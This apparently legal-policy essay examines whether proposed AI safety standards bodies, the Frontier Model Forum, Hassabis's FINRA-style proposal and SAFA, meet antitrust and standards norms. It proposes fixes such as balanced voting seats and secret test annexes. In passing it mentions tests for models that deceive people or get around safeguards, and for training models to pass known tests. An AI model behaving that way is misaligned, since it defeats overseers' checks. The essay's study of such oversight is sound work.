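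For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. If the best model that has been widely deployed for a year scores 60 on the relevant tests, and the best model released this month scores 90, a new model that scores 65 would still count as a frontier model. The Forum chose this definition to include more companies than the few at the front.

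This is a fairly generous test for developers. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equaled the best American models when it came out in July 2026. It would probably have passed, though that doesn't mean the Forum would have admitted Moonshot.

But the test leaves out everyone who doesn't build such a model, including hospitals that use one, security firms that test them, and startups with smaller models. ANSI's rules require openness to anyone a standard directly and materially affects, so the Forum doesn't meet the openness norm. It doesn't meet the balance norm either, because all its board members represent companies from a single interest category. The Forum promises to work with others in the field and may well ask outsiders for their views, but its governance description mentions no public comment period, outside votes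 or appeals.

The legal risk looks small at present. Pitofsky saw almost no antitrust danger in guidelines that companies don't agree to follow, and Judge Breyer gave a trade association considerable freedom to write specifications for its own members' products. The risk would grow if the Forum's members jointly agreed to follow its guidance, or if buyers began to treat that guidance as a neutral judgment on every company's models.

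### The proposal for an AI version of FINRA

SAFA grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. The US government had intervened abruptly in two model releases the month before he published it. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer its next model only to government-vetted partners at first.

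On July 14, 2026, Hassabis called for a US standards body that would test AI models before release, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

Under the proposal, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that reached certain scores would count as "Frontier-class." The developer would voluntarily share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would then test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be released in the United States.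 Models below the threshold, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt.

Hassabis addressed how much a company should know about a test beforehand, the issue that had divided antivirus vendors and their testers. The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass a test without making it safer. He gave no date for this change, so the developers might help write their own tests for years.

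In his essay, Hassabis would put independent technical experts on the body's board, along with representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download and modify their models. He told Axios that independent members should have a majority, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The proposal is much better in this respect than GSMA, which gave outsiders no seats on its board.

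A body with an independent majority could still lack balance. The proposal doesn't explain who would appoint the experts, and it has no seats for businesses that buy AI models. Most of the funding would come from the industry. ANSI's rules require a voter's interest category to reflect the business interests of whoever mainly funds that person's participation. If the body paid its experts with the developers' fees, someone could argue that they belonged in the producer category. The experts could reasonably answer that no single company controlled their pay.

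The proposal also has no appeals process, which might not matter while the tests were voluntary. Once they became mandatory, a company whose model failed would lose the American market for it and would need somewhere to argue that the test was wrong.

### A tilt switch for AI

An AI safety standard could exclude a competitor in the same way as the heater makers' clause on tilt switches. Hassabis wants the tests to check, among other practices, that a model produces human-readable text from which people can follow its reasoning. The safety argument for this is strong, because investigators can read the text for signs of deception. But a rule requiring readable reasoning would keep a newcomer's model off the market if it reasoned without writing such text, even if the newcomer had another way to detect deception that worked equally well.

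OMB would call that a prescriptive standard. A performance standard would require a developer to detect a certain share of deceptive behavior by any method. Such a standard could be much harder to write for AI than for heaters, because researchers can't easily count the deceptions they have failed to notice, while anyone can time how long a heater takes to shut off. A committee might choose the prescriptive rule in good faith because it can check whether developers comply.

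A judge would find it very hard to tell such a choice from an attempt to exclude the newcomer, and would have to look at the procedure, as in the heater case.

The choice of benchmarks could also affect competition. The leading developers could set the threshold so high that smaller rivals avoid the cost of testing, or just below the score of a popular open model so that its developer has to submit it for review. That developer may find some duties harder to carry out than its competitors do. For instance, the proposal would have developers work with the body on serious weaknesses discovered after release, but a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. This difficulty may be a good reason to test open models more carefully before release, and it is also a reason to give their developers a say in the rules.

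### FINRA's record

Several of Google's competitors welcomed the idea. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposed regulating technology companies, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

Broad support among competitors isn't much evidence that a plan is good for anyone else. The heater newcomer, for example, was happy with the ban on phone-controlled heaters. Kahn describes a series of complaints that FINRA has been too lenient with the firms that fund it. A former head of its enforcement department thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted," but it applied the label to no firms in the first year.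 SLCG, a consulting company, examined public records and found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG's clients include law firms that handle securities lawsuits and may benefit from such findings, but the difference is still striking.

These complaints are about a regulator that fails to protect customers from its members, whereas the antitrust cases mostly concern members who use a standard to keep out a rival. A body run by AI developers could have both problems if its founders pass its tests easily and a newcomer with a different design can't pass them. Balance addresses leniency better than exclusion, because customers have a reason to vote for strict tests. To avoid being excluded, a newcomer may need the right to be heard and to appeal.

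Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who leads the nonprofit LawZero, objected that the plan lacked a clear path from voluntary to mandatory testing. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

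The choice between these approaches has large antitrust consequences. If Congress created an agency to decide which AI models were safe, the developers could lobby for it under the *Noerr* doctrine, and the agency's decisions wouldn't be agreements among competitors. When competitors make the decisions themselves, the Sherman Act applies unless Congress has provided otherwise.

### How the government dropped out

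For a few weeks a federal version seemed likely. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the new regulator would have reported to the SEC.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, describes a plan that would have let both the AI industry and Wall Street firms help set the safety standards. This bears on balance because banks are large users of software and were worried about cyberattacks by people using AI, so they would have had a reason to resist a weak security test. They also have the money and expertise to argue their position on a technical committee much more effectively than ordinary consumers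 could, though they might not have represented the public very well.

The Trump administration drafted and internally circulated an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models. The order had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also reported the delay, and added that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. Such a ban would have removed some of the competitors that a standard written by American companies could harm most.

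Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns about a national regulator in a call with President Trump in mid-August. By then, according to Politico reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, the White House was choosing between a body like FINRA and a voluntary rating system like the Motion Picture Association's for films. The industry would have run either one. 李 attributes the stall to opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia.

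李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. That may have encouraged the three companies to go ahead, but it isn't an antitrust exemption. The New York Stock Exchange had a much better argument for an exemption in *Silver*, because Congress had required it to police its members, and it still lost. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations. That authority comes from securities law. Even the federal plan might therefore have needed an act of Congress to protect the developers from antitrust suits, and a body without government oversight has a weaker claim to protection.

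### What SAFA is supposed to do

The three companies had been discussing a standards body before September 12, when Amodei publicly called on AI developers to coordinate their testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15. On September 24, The Information reported that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

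*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA's standards would cover how to test a model before release, how developers report safety incidents, and who may work as an outside auditor. 李 adds that SAFA would spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. These tasks carry different antitrust risks.

A standard for reporting incidents is probably the safest. A developer that has to report a security failure can still sell its model, and everyone benefits from learning how the failure happened. The main danger is that competitors could read the reports and learn what the developer is working on. Testing before release carries the same danger. If SAFA had a board of company representatives, as the Forum does, and the board saw the test schedule, each developer could learn weeks in advance when its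 rivals planned to launch.

Certifying auditors creates a conflict much like the one between NSS Labs and the antivirus vendors. An auditor that SAFA refused to certify might lose the business of every frontier developer. Those developers would be its potential customers and the subjects of its audits, and they would also be behind the rules on who may audit them. They would have good reasons to reject incompetent auditors but might also be tempted to reject strict ones. Such a standard would directly affect auditors, but nobody has reported that they would have a vote on it.

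The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests some models, but members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The group also had not decided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

The working group had reportedly considered several people for senior positions, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group hadn't yet approached some of the candidates. They could bring expertise and an independent reputation, but their presence alone wouldn't show who controlled the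 standards, because an adviser without a vote can't stop three companies from approving a clause. METR would also have its own interest in the rules for auditors, which is a good reason to ask for its advice and to disclose the interest.

### Who would be outside

According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models reached a threshold that SAFA itself would set. SAFA had not decided who could become a member.

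Being left out of the evaluations could help a company at first by sparing it their cost and delay. But if customers start asking for models that have passed, the company would be at a disadvantage and would have to meet standards its competitors wrote without it. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry for this reason, particularly for open-source developers.

Meta may not want to join, given Zuckerberg's objections to a regulator. The norm of openness requires only that a company be able to participate on reasonable terms. If SAFA offered Meta a seat and Meta refused, as Golden Bridge skipped meetings at 3GPP, Meta would have trouble complaining later that the process was closed.

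Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as agreeing that AI needs safeguards and saying the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to object, as Radiant Burners and Hydrolevel did. The word "cartel" suggests price fixing, which nobody has shown, but openness and balance are meant to address his question about who participates.

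Neither SAFA's enforcement powers nor its voting rules were public in late September. The working group may have settled some of these since.

### Slower and more open routes

Other organizations were already writing AI standards through more open processes. One is SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National delegations vote in it, so a company can't outvote others just by sending more people. Americans take part through a group run by INCITS, an ANSI-accredited standards body for information technology. A startup that disliked a draft could join that group and argue for a different US position, but it would have to persuade other Americans and then other countries.

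People who don't work for frontier developers can have real influence in SC 42. James Gealy of the AI risk organization SaferAI edits a draft SC 42 standard on benchmarking language models and on red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. He also edits a preliminary project on the safety of AI models and systems, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Gealy spent 15 years testing and operating spacecraft. SAFA's reported plans don't rule out having someone like him edit a standard, but SAFA would have to invite him.

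In 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the early stage of this work by writing preliminary AI standards, called "zero drafts," with comments from the public. NIST then hands each draft to private standards bodies, which can change it and run their own votes. This reduces the advantage that companies get from writing the first draft themselves, as the five heater makers could under ANSI's rules. The body that takes over a draft still has to meet the norms for it to become a consensus standard, even if NIST consulted widely.

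MLCommons is more like the developers' own bodies. It is a consortium of companies and academics that became known for benchmarks of computing speed, and it now also publishes a chatbot safety benchmark. As a consortium, it doesn't have to follow ANSI's procedures. Its membership is broader than the Forum's and includes chip makers and university researchers, who don't all gain from the same result. That helps with balance but doesn't by itself give objectors a written answer or an appeal.

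The strongest argument for letting frontier developers work separately is that open processes haven't produced what is needed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that existing risk-management standards are often abstract, weren't written with frontier AI in mind, and are updated too slowly. It recommends combining the rigor of international standards with the more specific methods in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks.

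Hassabis expects the tests to need updating perhaps every three months. Under ANSI's ordinary rules, the public comment period alone can take half that time or more, and even the faster route for provisional standards requires a committee vote. A new test for a dangerous cyber capability could be out of date by the time a committee approved it.

Speed is a good reason to let a small group of experts revise particular test questions, but a much weaker reason to let three companies alone decide which models need testing, which auditors may test them, or what happens to a company that fails. Those decisions change less often and are the ones a competitor is most likely to challenge.

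### Scores, norm by norm

Hassabis's proposal has its own column below because it called for federal oversight and an independent majority on the board. The companies might not keep either feature in SAFA.

| Norm | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Not met. The Frontier Model Forum ties membership to having a frontier model. | Partly met. Hassabis wants open-source representatives on the board, but names no seats for customers. | Unknown. 李 reports that membership was undecided. |
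| Balance | Not met. The Frontier Model Forum has a board of member representatives. | Partly met. Hassabis told Axios that most board members should be independent. | Unknown. Stan names three developers as the planners, but no voting members. |
| Due process | Unknown. The Frontier Model Forum describes no procedure for objections. | Unknown. Hassabis would consult developers on tests, but describes no procedure for objections. | Unknown. 李 describes no procedure for objections. |
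| Appeals | Unknown. The Frontier Model Forum describes no appeals process. | Unknown. Hassabis describes no appeals process. | Unknown. 李 describes no appeals process. |
| Consensus | Unknown. The Frontier Model Forum gives no voting rule for its guidance. | Unknown. Hassabis gives no voting rule. | Unknown. Stan gives no voting rule. |

The Forum fails on openness and balance by design, because it exists to bring together companies with frontier models. A comment period on its draft guidance wouldn't change who sits on its board. It could have excellent internal procedures for handling objections and still fail on both.

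All of SAFA's scores are unknown because it hasn't started. It is still looking for a chief executive, so it would be unfair to count the lack of an appeals panel or other rules as failures. It would also be wrong to assume that the founders will adopt the features Hassabis proposed in July, since they have already dropped the most prominent one, federal oversight.

If the three founders were the only voters, SAFA would fail on balance whatever its other rules, because producers would hold every vote. ANSI's criteria for a safety standard would limit them to a third. Decisions made before any vote could also be a problem. In the GSMA case, the Justice Department objected partly because operators had fixed the requirements before other companies took part. A critic could make the same objection to SAFA if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic choose the benchmarks and the rules for auditors now and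 invite others in afterward.

### What failing the norms would cost

Neither body could get its documents approved as American National Standards without ANSI accreditation and a broader group of voters. This hardly matters for the Forum, which doesn't claim to write consensus standards. It might matter more for SAFA if it hopes regulators will adopt its standards. Under OMB's Circular, federal agencies could still use SAFA's standards if no suitable consensus standard existed, and there may well be none for frontier AI for some time.

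Protection under the SDOAA would be doubtful. The Forum doesn't appear to qualify, because it lacks openness and balance. To qualify, SAFA would have to write all five attributes into its procedures and notify the antitrust agencies of its work. If it didn't, a company that won an antitrust suit could collect triple damages from SAFA as well as its members. The NSS Labs case left open who has to prove compliance, so a new body couldn't count on ending a lawsuit early by invoking the Act.

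As members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would face triple damages either way, so having a weaker defense would matter more to them. In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court looked for both expert judgment and protection from bias. SAFA could surely find experts, but with only three companies voting, it would have little evidence of protection from bias. Its members also could not argue, as the defendants did against Golden Bridge, that more than 100 other companies had voted the same way.

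None of this would make SAFA illegal. A competitor would still have to prove that the three companies agreed on something that unreasonably restrained trade. If customers kept buying models that hadn't passed SAFA's tests, the competitor would probably lose, as Consolidated Metal did over its sucker rods. It would have a much stronger case if it couldn't sell its models without SAFA's approval. Google, for example, also runs a large cloud service through which businesses rent AI models. If it agreed with other cloud companies to offer only models that met SAFA's standards, an excluded developer could compare itself to Radiant Burners, whose customers couldn't get gas for a burner without the association's seal.

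An agreement to slow down would carry more antitrust risk than a testing standard. Hassabis suggested that his safety body might coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. Companies that agree to delay better products limit what customers can buy, as the heater makers did with their ban on phone control. The reason for a slowdown could be far more serious than any reason for banning a heater feature, and a court might consider that under the rule of reason. But if a court found the agreement illegal per se, fair procedures wouldn't make it lawful.

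AI companies evidently see the risk, since they have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks the companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the argument over an exemption suggests. Lawyers were still debating the point in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

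Miller's view is easier to accept for shared tests and incident reports than for a slowdown. Three developers can agree on how to measure a model's ability to write malicious software while each still decides when to release its own model. If they also agree on release dates, customers lose the benefit of competition between them, and a court would expect a much stronger justification.

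## Could a developer-led AI body be made to comply?

Nothing in SAFA's reported plans would stop its founders from giving outsiders votes, answering objections in writing or setting up an appeals panel. But the founders may have good reasons to exclude outsiders from some of the work.

### Reasons for working in private

Some tests are dangerous to publish. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester needs questions that only a specialist could answer, and an answer key. Publishing the key would help the people the test is supposed to guard against. A collection of prompts that get past a model's safeguards is dangerous in the same way.

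That justifies hiding the content of such tests from the public, but not putting developers in charge of them. Even Hassabis wants the tests to eventually be kept secret from developers. If SAFA's founders wrote the tests, the companies that would gain most from knowing the questions would already know them.

Disclosing results can also be dangerous, since a foreign intelligence service could use a detailed account of a model's abilities to decide which model to steal. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, detailed findings that stay confidential with the developer, and classified reports on dangerous capabilities. They want the body to set these levels of disclosure before it has anything to classify, because official secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits.

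Protecting trade secrets requires keeping test results confidential much more than the tests themselves. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the details of how companies train and evaluate their models are either proprietary or known only to insiders. Testing an unreleased model could expose some of these details. But a rule for testing models doesn't have to contain any company's secrets, and a developer should worry mainly about its competitors. OpenAI's staff have no more right to read Anthropic's test report than a hospital's representative does. If a developer needed to reveal a secret to show that a proposed clause wouldn't work, it could give the evidence to neutral staff, who would summarize it for the voters.

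An AI standards body could move quickly without keeping its tests or results secret if it put fewer decisions through the full procedure. At FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could let its staff replace outdated test questions this way and keep full votes for changes in what a model must achieve. But someone would have to decide which changes are minor. Replacing 200 hacking exercises with 200 harder ones may look like maintenance but could make a rival's model fail, so anyone affected should be able to demand a full vote.

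The best argument for developer control is expertise. Thomas, who wrote the article as a Harvard law student, says outsiders lack the knowledge to write good rules, the knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the government can't match the industry's pay. He would lend the companies' researchers to the committees that write the rules. This is sensible, but researchers can help draft rules without their companies holding all the votes. The National Fire Protection Association's expert panel evaluated plastic conduit with no interest holding more than a third of its seats.

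Balance is a weaker safeguard if most voters cannot check what developers tell them. Independent evaluators could check some of those claims if developers gave them access to the models.

### Eighteen seats

The most direct repair is to let a consensus body approve SAFA's standards and to hold developers to a third of its seats. SAFA could do this with or without ANSI accreditation, though accreditation would add audits and an outside appeal. One possible body of 18 voters might look like this:

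| Category | Seats | Possible members | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | SAFA's three founders, another frontier developer, a startup, an open-model developer | All six may want easy tests |
| Users | 5 | A bank, a hospital, a software company, a state government, a small-business group | They may depend on a developer's model |
| Testers and auditors | 3 | Two nonprofit evaluators, an auditing firm | Developers hire them and control their access to models |
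| General interest | 3 | A security researcher, a biosecurity specialist, a consumer group | They may rely on developers for grants or free computing |
| Government | 1 | A federal technical agency | It may face political pressure |

The startup and the open-model developer count as producers, since ANSI doesn't let a body split a category to get around the balance requirement. Reserving two seats for these competitors of the founders would give them a hearing, but they could still lose every vote within the producer category.

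The users are the weakest part of the list because they may depend on the developers. Suppose the software company built its main product on one developer's model. It would lose customers if that developer raised prices or delayed access to the next version, so it might vote with the developer without being asked. If it did, the developers' side would have seven of 18 votes, enough to block a standard under a two-thirds rule. ANSI's rule on voter categories covers who pays for a person's participation, which wouldn't reveal this dependence.

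SAFA could make voters disclose what they buy from developers and any discounts or grants they receive. It could also prefer users that buy from several developers and can switch between them. A cloud company that resells AI models should count as a developer even if it also uses them.

The outsiders would need money to take part. Nguyen and colleagues argue that AI companies should not pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, and that the industry should pay for shared testing tools instead. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes raising the money through a charge on companies that sell computing power. That would make the body less dependent on any single developer, but Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop models. Money from outside the industry would carry less risk of industry influence but would probably be much harder to find.

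This seat list would formally satisfy the balance norm, and it would satisfy the openness norm if anyone affected could apply and the fees were low. The body would still need rules for answering objections, a voting threshold and an appeals process. The three founders could also still write the entire first draft.

### A public standard with a secret annex

A standard could require every heater to shut off within one second of tipping over, whatever the angle, while the laboratory kept the test angles secret. Everyone could read and vote on the requirement, but no manufacturer could adjust its switch to work only at the tested angles. Heaters with electronic sensors would have the same chance of passing as those with mechanical switches.

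An AI standard could work similarly. The public part would specify which models need testing, which abilities the tests measure, how the body sets a passing score, who may run the tests, and how a developer can dispute a result. The questions, answer keys and attack prompts would go into a restricted annex.

NIST's ANSI-accredited *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025) already allows a draft to include an annex that isn't up for approval, if a clear statement identifies it. The annex wouldn't be part of the American National Standard. Such an annex is acceptable for test questions, but SAFA's founders could abuse it by putting a real requirement there, such as the rule that a model must produce readable reasoning. The public text should therefore contain every requirement, and the annex only ways of checking them.

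Someone also has to check the annex. A small group of users, testers and government experts could review the questions and report whether they match the public text. Developers can't sit in this group if they mustn't know the questions, so they could complain that outsiders were writing unfair tests. SAFA could partly answer this complaint by publishing questions once it stops using them, except those that would still help an attacker.

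With these limits, an annex is compatible with openness and consensus because everyone can still debate the requirements. It weakens due process more, because a developer can't fully contest the result of a test it can't see. If a company's model failed, SAFA would at least have to tell the company what the model did wrong. The New York Stock Exchange lost *Silver* after refusing to give even that much explanation.

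### Polling a list

A standards body can reach consensus without meetings by using the canvass method, in which it sends a draft to a list of affected organizations and counts their ballots. The Information Technology Laboratory at NIST has been an ANSI-accredited standards body since 1984 and uses this method.

NIST first writes to organizations that it knows are affected or that have asked to take part, and gives them at least 30 days to respond. It lists those that agree by interest category and sends each one the draft, a short history of its development, and the names and categories of the other voters. They have 30 days to vote, and NIST can add 15 more if a voter gives a good reason.

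NIST's rule requires approval by two-thirds of those voting and a majority of the whole list, leaving out abstentions and "no" votes without reasons. The majority requirement makes low turnout less dangerous. In the earlier example, six heater makers could pass their ban because eight other voters never returned their ballots. Under NIST's rule the ban would fail, since six isn't a majority of the list. But unexplained "no" votes still wouldn't count.

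If objections remain, NIST recirculates them to the voters, which takes another 30 days. Since public comment and the first ballot together take 45 days, a disputed update could take as little as 75 days once a draft is ready, plus the time to answer objections and get ANSI's approval. This would be barely fast enough for the quarterly updates Hassabis expects. But NIST can recruit voters for a whole group of standards at once, so it wouldn't have to rebuild the list for each update.

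SAFA could write a draft and ask NIST to run the canvass. The founders would contribute their knowledge without choosing the voters. This would do much to secure consensus and due process, and NIST's procedures also provide an appeal.

Balance would depend on who is on the list of voters. NIST limits any category to 50% of the voters, and exceeding that limit requires two more attempts to recruit others. An AI safety standard should use ANSI's one-third criterion instead. Openness would be only partly met, because an organization that isn't on the list could comment but couldn't vote. The voters would also see the draft only after the founders had made the main choices. The Justice Department made a similar complaint about GSMA's operators.

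NIST's accreditation covers "information exchange relating to automatic data processing and related systems," and its current voter categories are for biometric systems, such as fingerprint databases. A common format for reporting AI incidents might fit within the accreditation, but a rule on which models are too dangerous to release probably wouldn't. For such a rule, NIST would need broader accreditation, or another accredited body would have to run the canvass.

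NIST also has a good safeguard for interpreting finished standards. It drafts an interpretation with outside experts, publishes the draft, sends it to everyone on the list that approved the standard, and reviews their comments before issuing a final answer. Under that procedure, Hardin couldn't have answered a letter he had helped to write without others reviewing his answer first.

### Outside judges for appeals

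SAFA could set up an independent appeals panel without changing anything else. NIST's panels have three members with no stake in the dispute, and each side must find at least two of them acceptable. NIST must answer a complaint within 30 days, and the panel must give a written decision with reasons within 30 days.

This would satisfy much of the appeals norm but wouldn't give outsiders any say in the standard. When an objector wins, a NIST panel returns the matter to NIST or to the voters. If three developers held all of SAFA's votes, they could correct the procedural mistake and pass the same clause again.

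ANSI requires only procedural appeals. A company whose model failed a safety test might need to argue that the test itself was wrong. SAFA's panel should therefore include technical experts who can read the secret annex and order a new test.

Even a quick appeal could take too long for a developer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, suggests that Congress set deadlines for reviewing such decisions and specify whether a company can release its model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. SAFA could write similar terms into its own rules. Releasing the model during an appeal makes sense when the dispute is about paperwork, but it would defeat the purpose of the test if the results showed that the model could help make a weapon.

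### An independent majority and the FINRA model

Many people want an AI body to copy FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with any industry member. In a consensus body, by contrast, a user gets a vote because the standard affects it. A retired judge could be an excellent public governor, but she might not know whether a test catches the mistakes that matter in a hospital.

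An independent majority would therefore keep developers from controlling SAFA, but it wouldn't make SAFA balanced. FINRA's industry governors, for example, hold about 45% of the seats, well above the one-third criterion for a safety standard. Changing the board's membership also wouldn't give outsiders the right to take part, require written answers to objections or create an appeals process.

Thomas would have technical staff draft the rules and the board approve them. New members would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. He hopes to find independents whom the industry respects, but his rule would also let the industry block candidates it expected to be strict.

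He argues in his April article that developers would gain little by using the rules to shut out competitors, because compliance adds comparatively little to the billions of dollars it already costs to build a frontier model. That addresses the complaint about cost but not the one about design, since a rule requiring a mechanical tilt switch shuts out an electronic sensor even if compliance costs nothing.

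Under the proposal in the July article, foreign AI companies would have to follow the rules without votes or board seats. Thomas has strong security reasons for keeping a Chinese company away from tests of hacking ability. But the proposal would also exclude Cohere, a Canadian company whose chief executive has asked who gets to participate, from voting or sitting on the board.

### What government supervision adds

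Besides its board, the FINRA model includes compulsory membership for brokerage firms and oversight by the SEC, which can change or cancel FINRA's rules. A firm can appeal a penalty first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The outside reviews cover the substance of a decision as well as the procedure.

The supervision also matters for antitrust. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision in *Silver*, but Congress greatly expanded its control over self-regulators in 1975, as the Cato Institute recounts. Thomas writes that FINRA can coordinate rules among rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress put the arrangement into law. Copying FINRA's 12-to-10 board would not by itself give SAFA that protection.

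Supervision doesn't remove the temptation to collude. In 1994 economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide, even though the SEC already supervised the organization that regulated the dealers. The SEC later required that organization to have more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

Courts generally don't let Congress hand coercive power to a private group unless public officials keep the final say. A federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The Cato Institute concludes that strong supervision tends to bring back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It proposes leaving research and testing to several specialized private bodies, while federal agencies would make or promptly review any decision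 to block a model.

That division would suit SAFA well. If SAFA designed tests and a federal agency decided which results should stop a release, rivals wouldn't be voting on who could enter their market. Balance and appeals would still matter, because an unfair test could mislead the agency.

Thomas thinks a full self-regulatory organization needs an act of Congress. He suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. CAISI could then approve the group's testing guidelines. SAFA's founders can't take either step by themselves.

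### Existing law, guidance or an exemption

Many lawyers think the developers can cooperate on safety without special protection. Miller points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and government oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a joint slowdown. One replied that a standards body could work within current law. Another opposed an exemption because they thought the government should regulate AI directly.

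Most of the experts opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked the Justice Department and the FTC for guidance on AI safety while the agencies were considering new collaboration guidelines. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). In April the Trump administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities.

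The uncertainty seems to have affected companies' behavior. Just Security quotes testimony by Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and hadn't discussed how to stop it. He represents the companies that want clearer protection, and stopping distillation would also protect their sales from cheaper models. Still, an engineer who finds a security flaw in several companies' models would plausibly hesitate to call a competitor if a lawyer had to approve the call first.

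Just Security argues that business review letters are too slow for this because they often take months. That objection is good when engineers need to warn each other about a flaw today, but much weaker for a standards body that will use the same procedures for years. GSMA got a letter about its new voting system, and SAFA could ask for one covering its voters, secret annex and appeals panel.

A letter or policy statement wouldn't prevent lawsuits by private companies or claims under state law. In 2014, the two agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and the next year Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. People at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of an exemption bill, argued in *Just Security* that Congress should do the same for AI. A proposal in *Lawfare* would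 create safe harbors for safety work or copy the cybersecurity exemption.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse." The Trump administration's "moat-digging" remark, which Law360 reported, also targeted a request for broad immunity, so it is weak evidence of whether the Justice Department would challenge a standards body with outside voters.

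### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrower exemption on July 23, 2026. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) presented it as a defense against Chinese espionage. The bill itself, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also covers AI that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, disrupt critical infrastructure or escape human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create such dangers.

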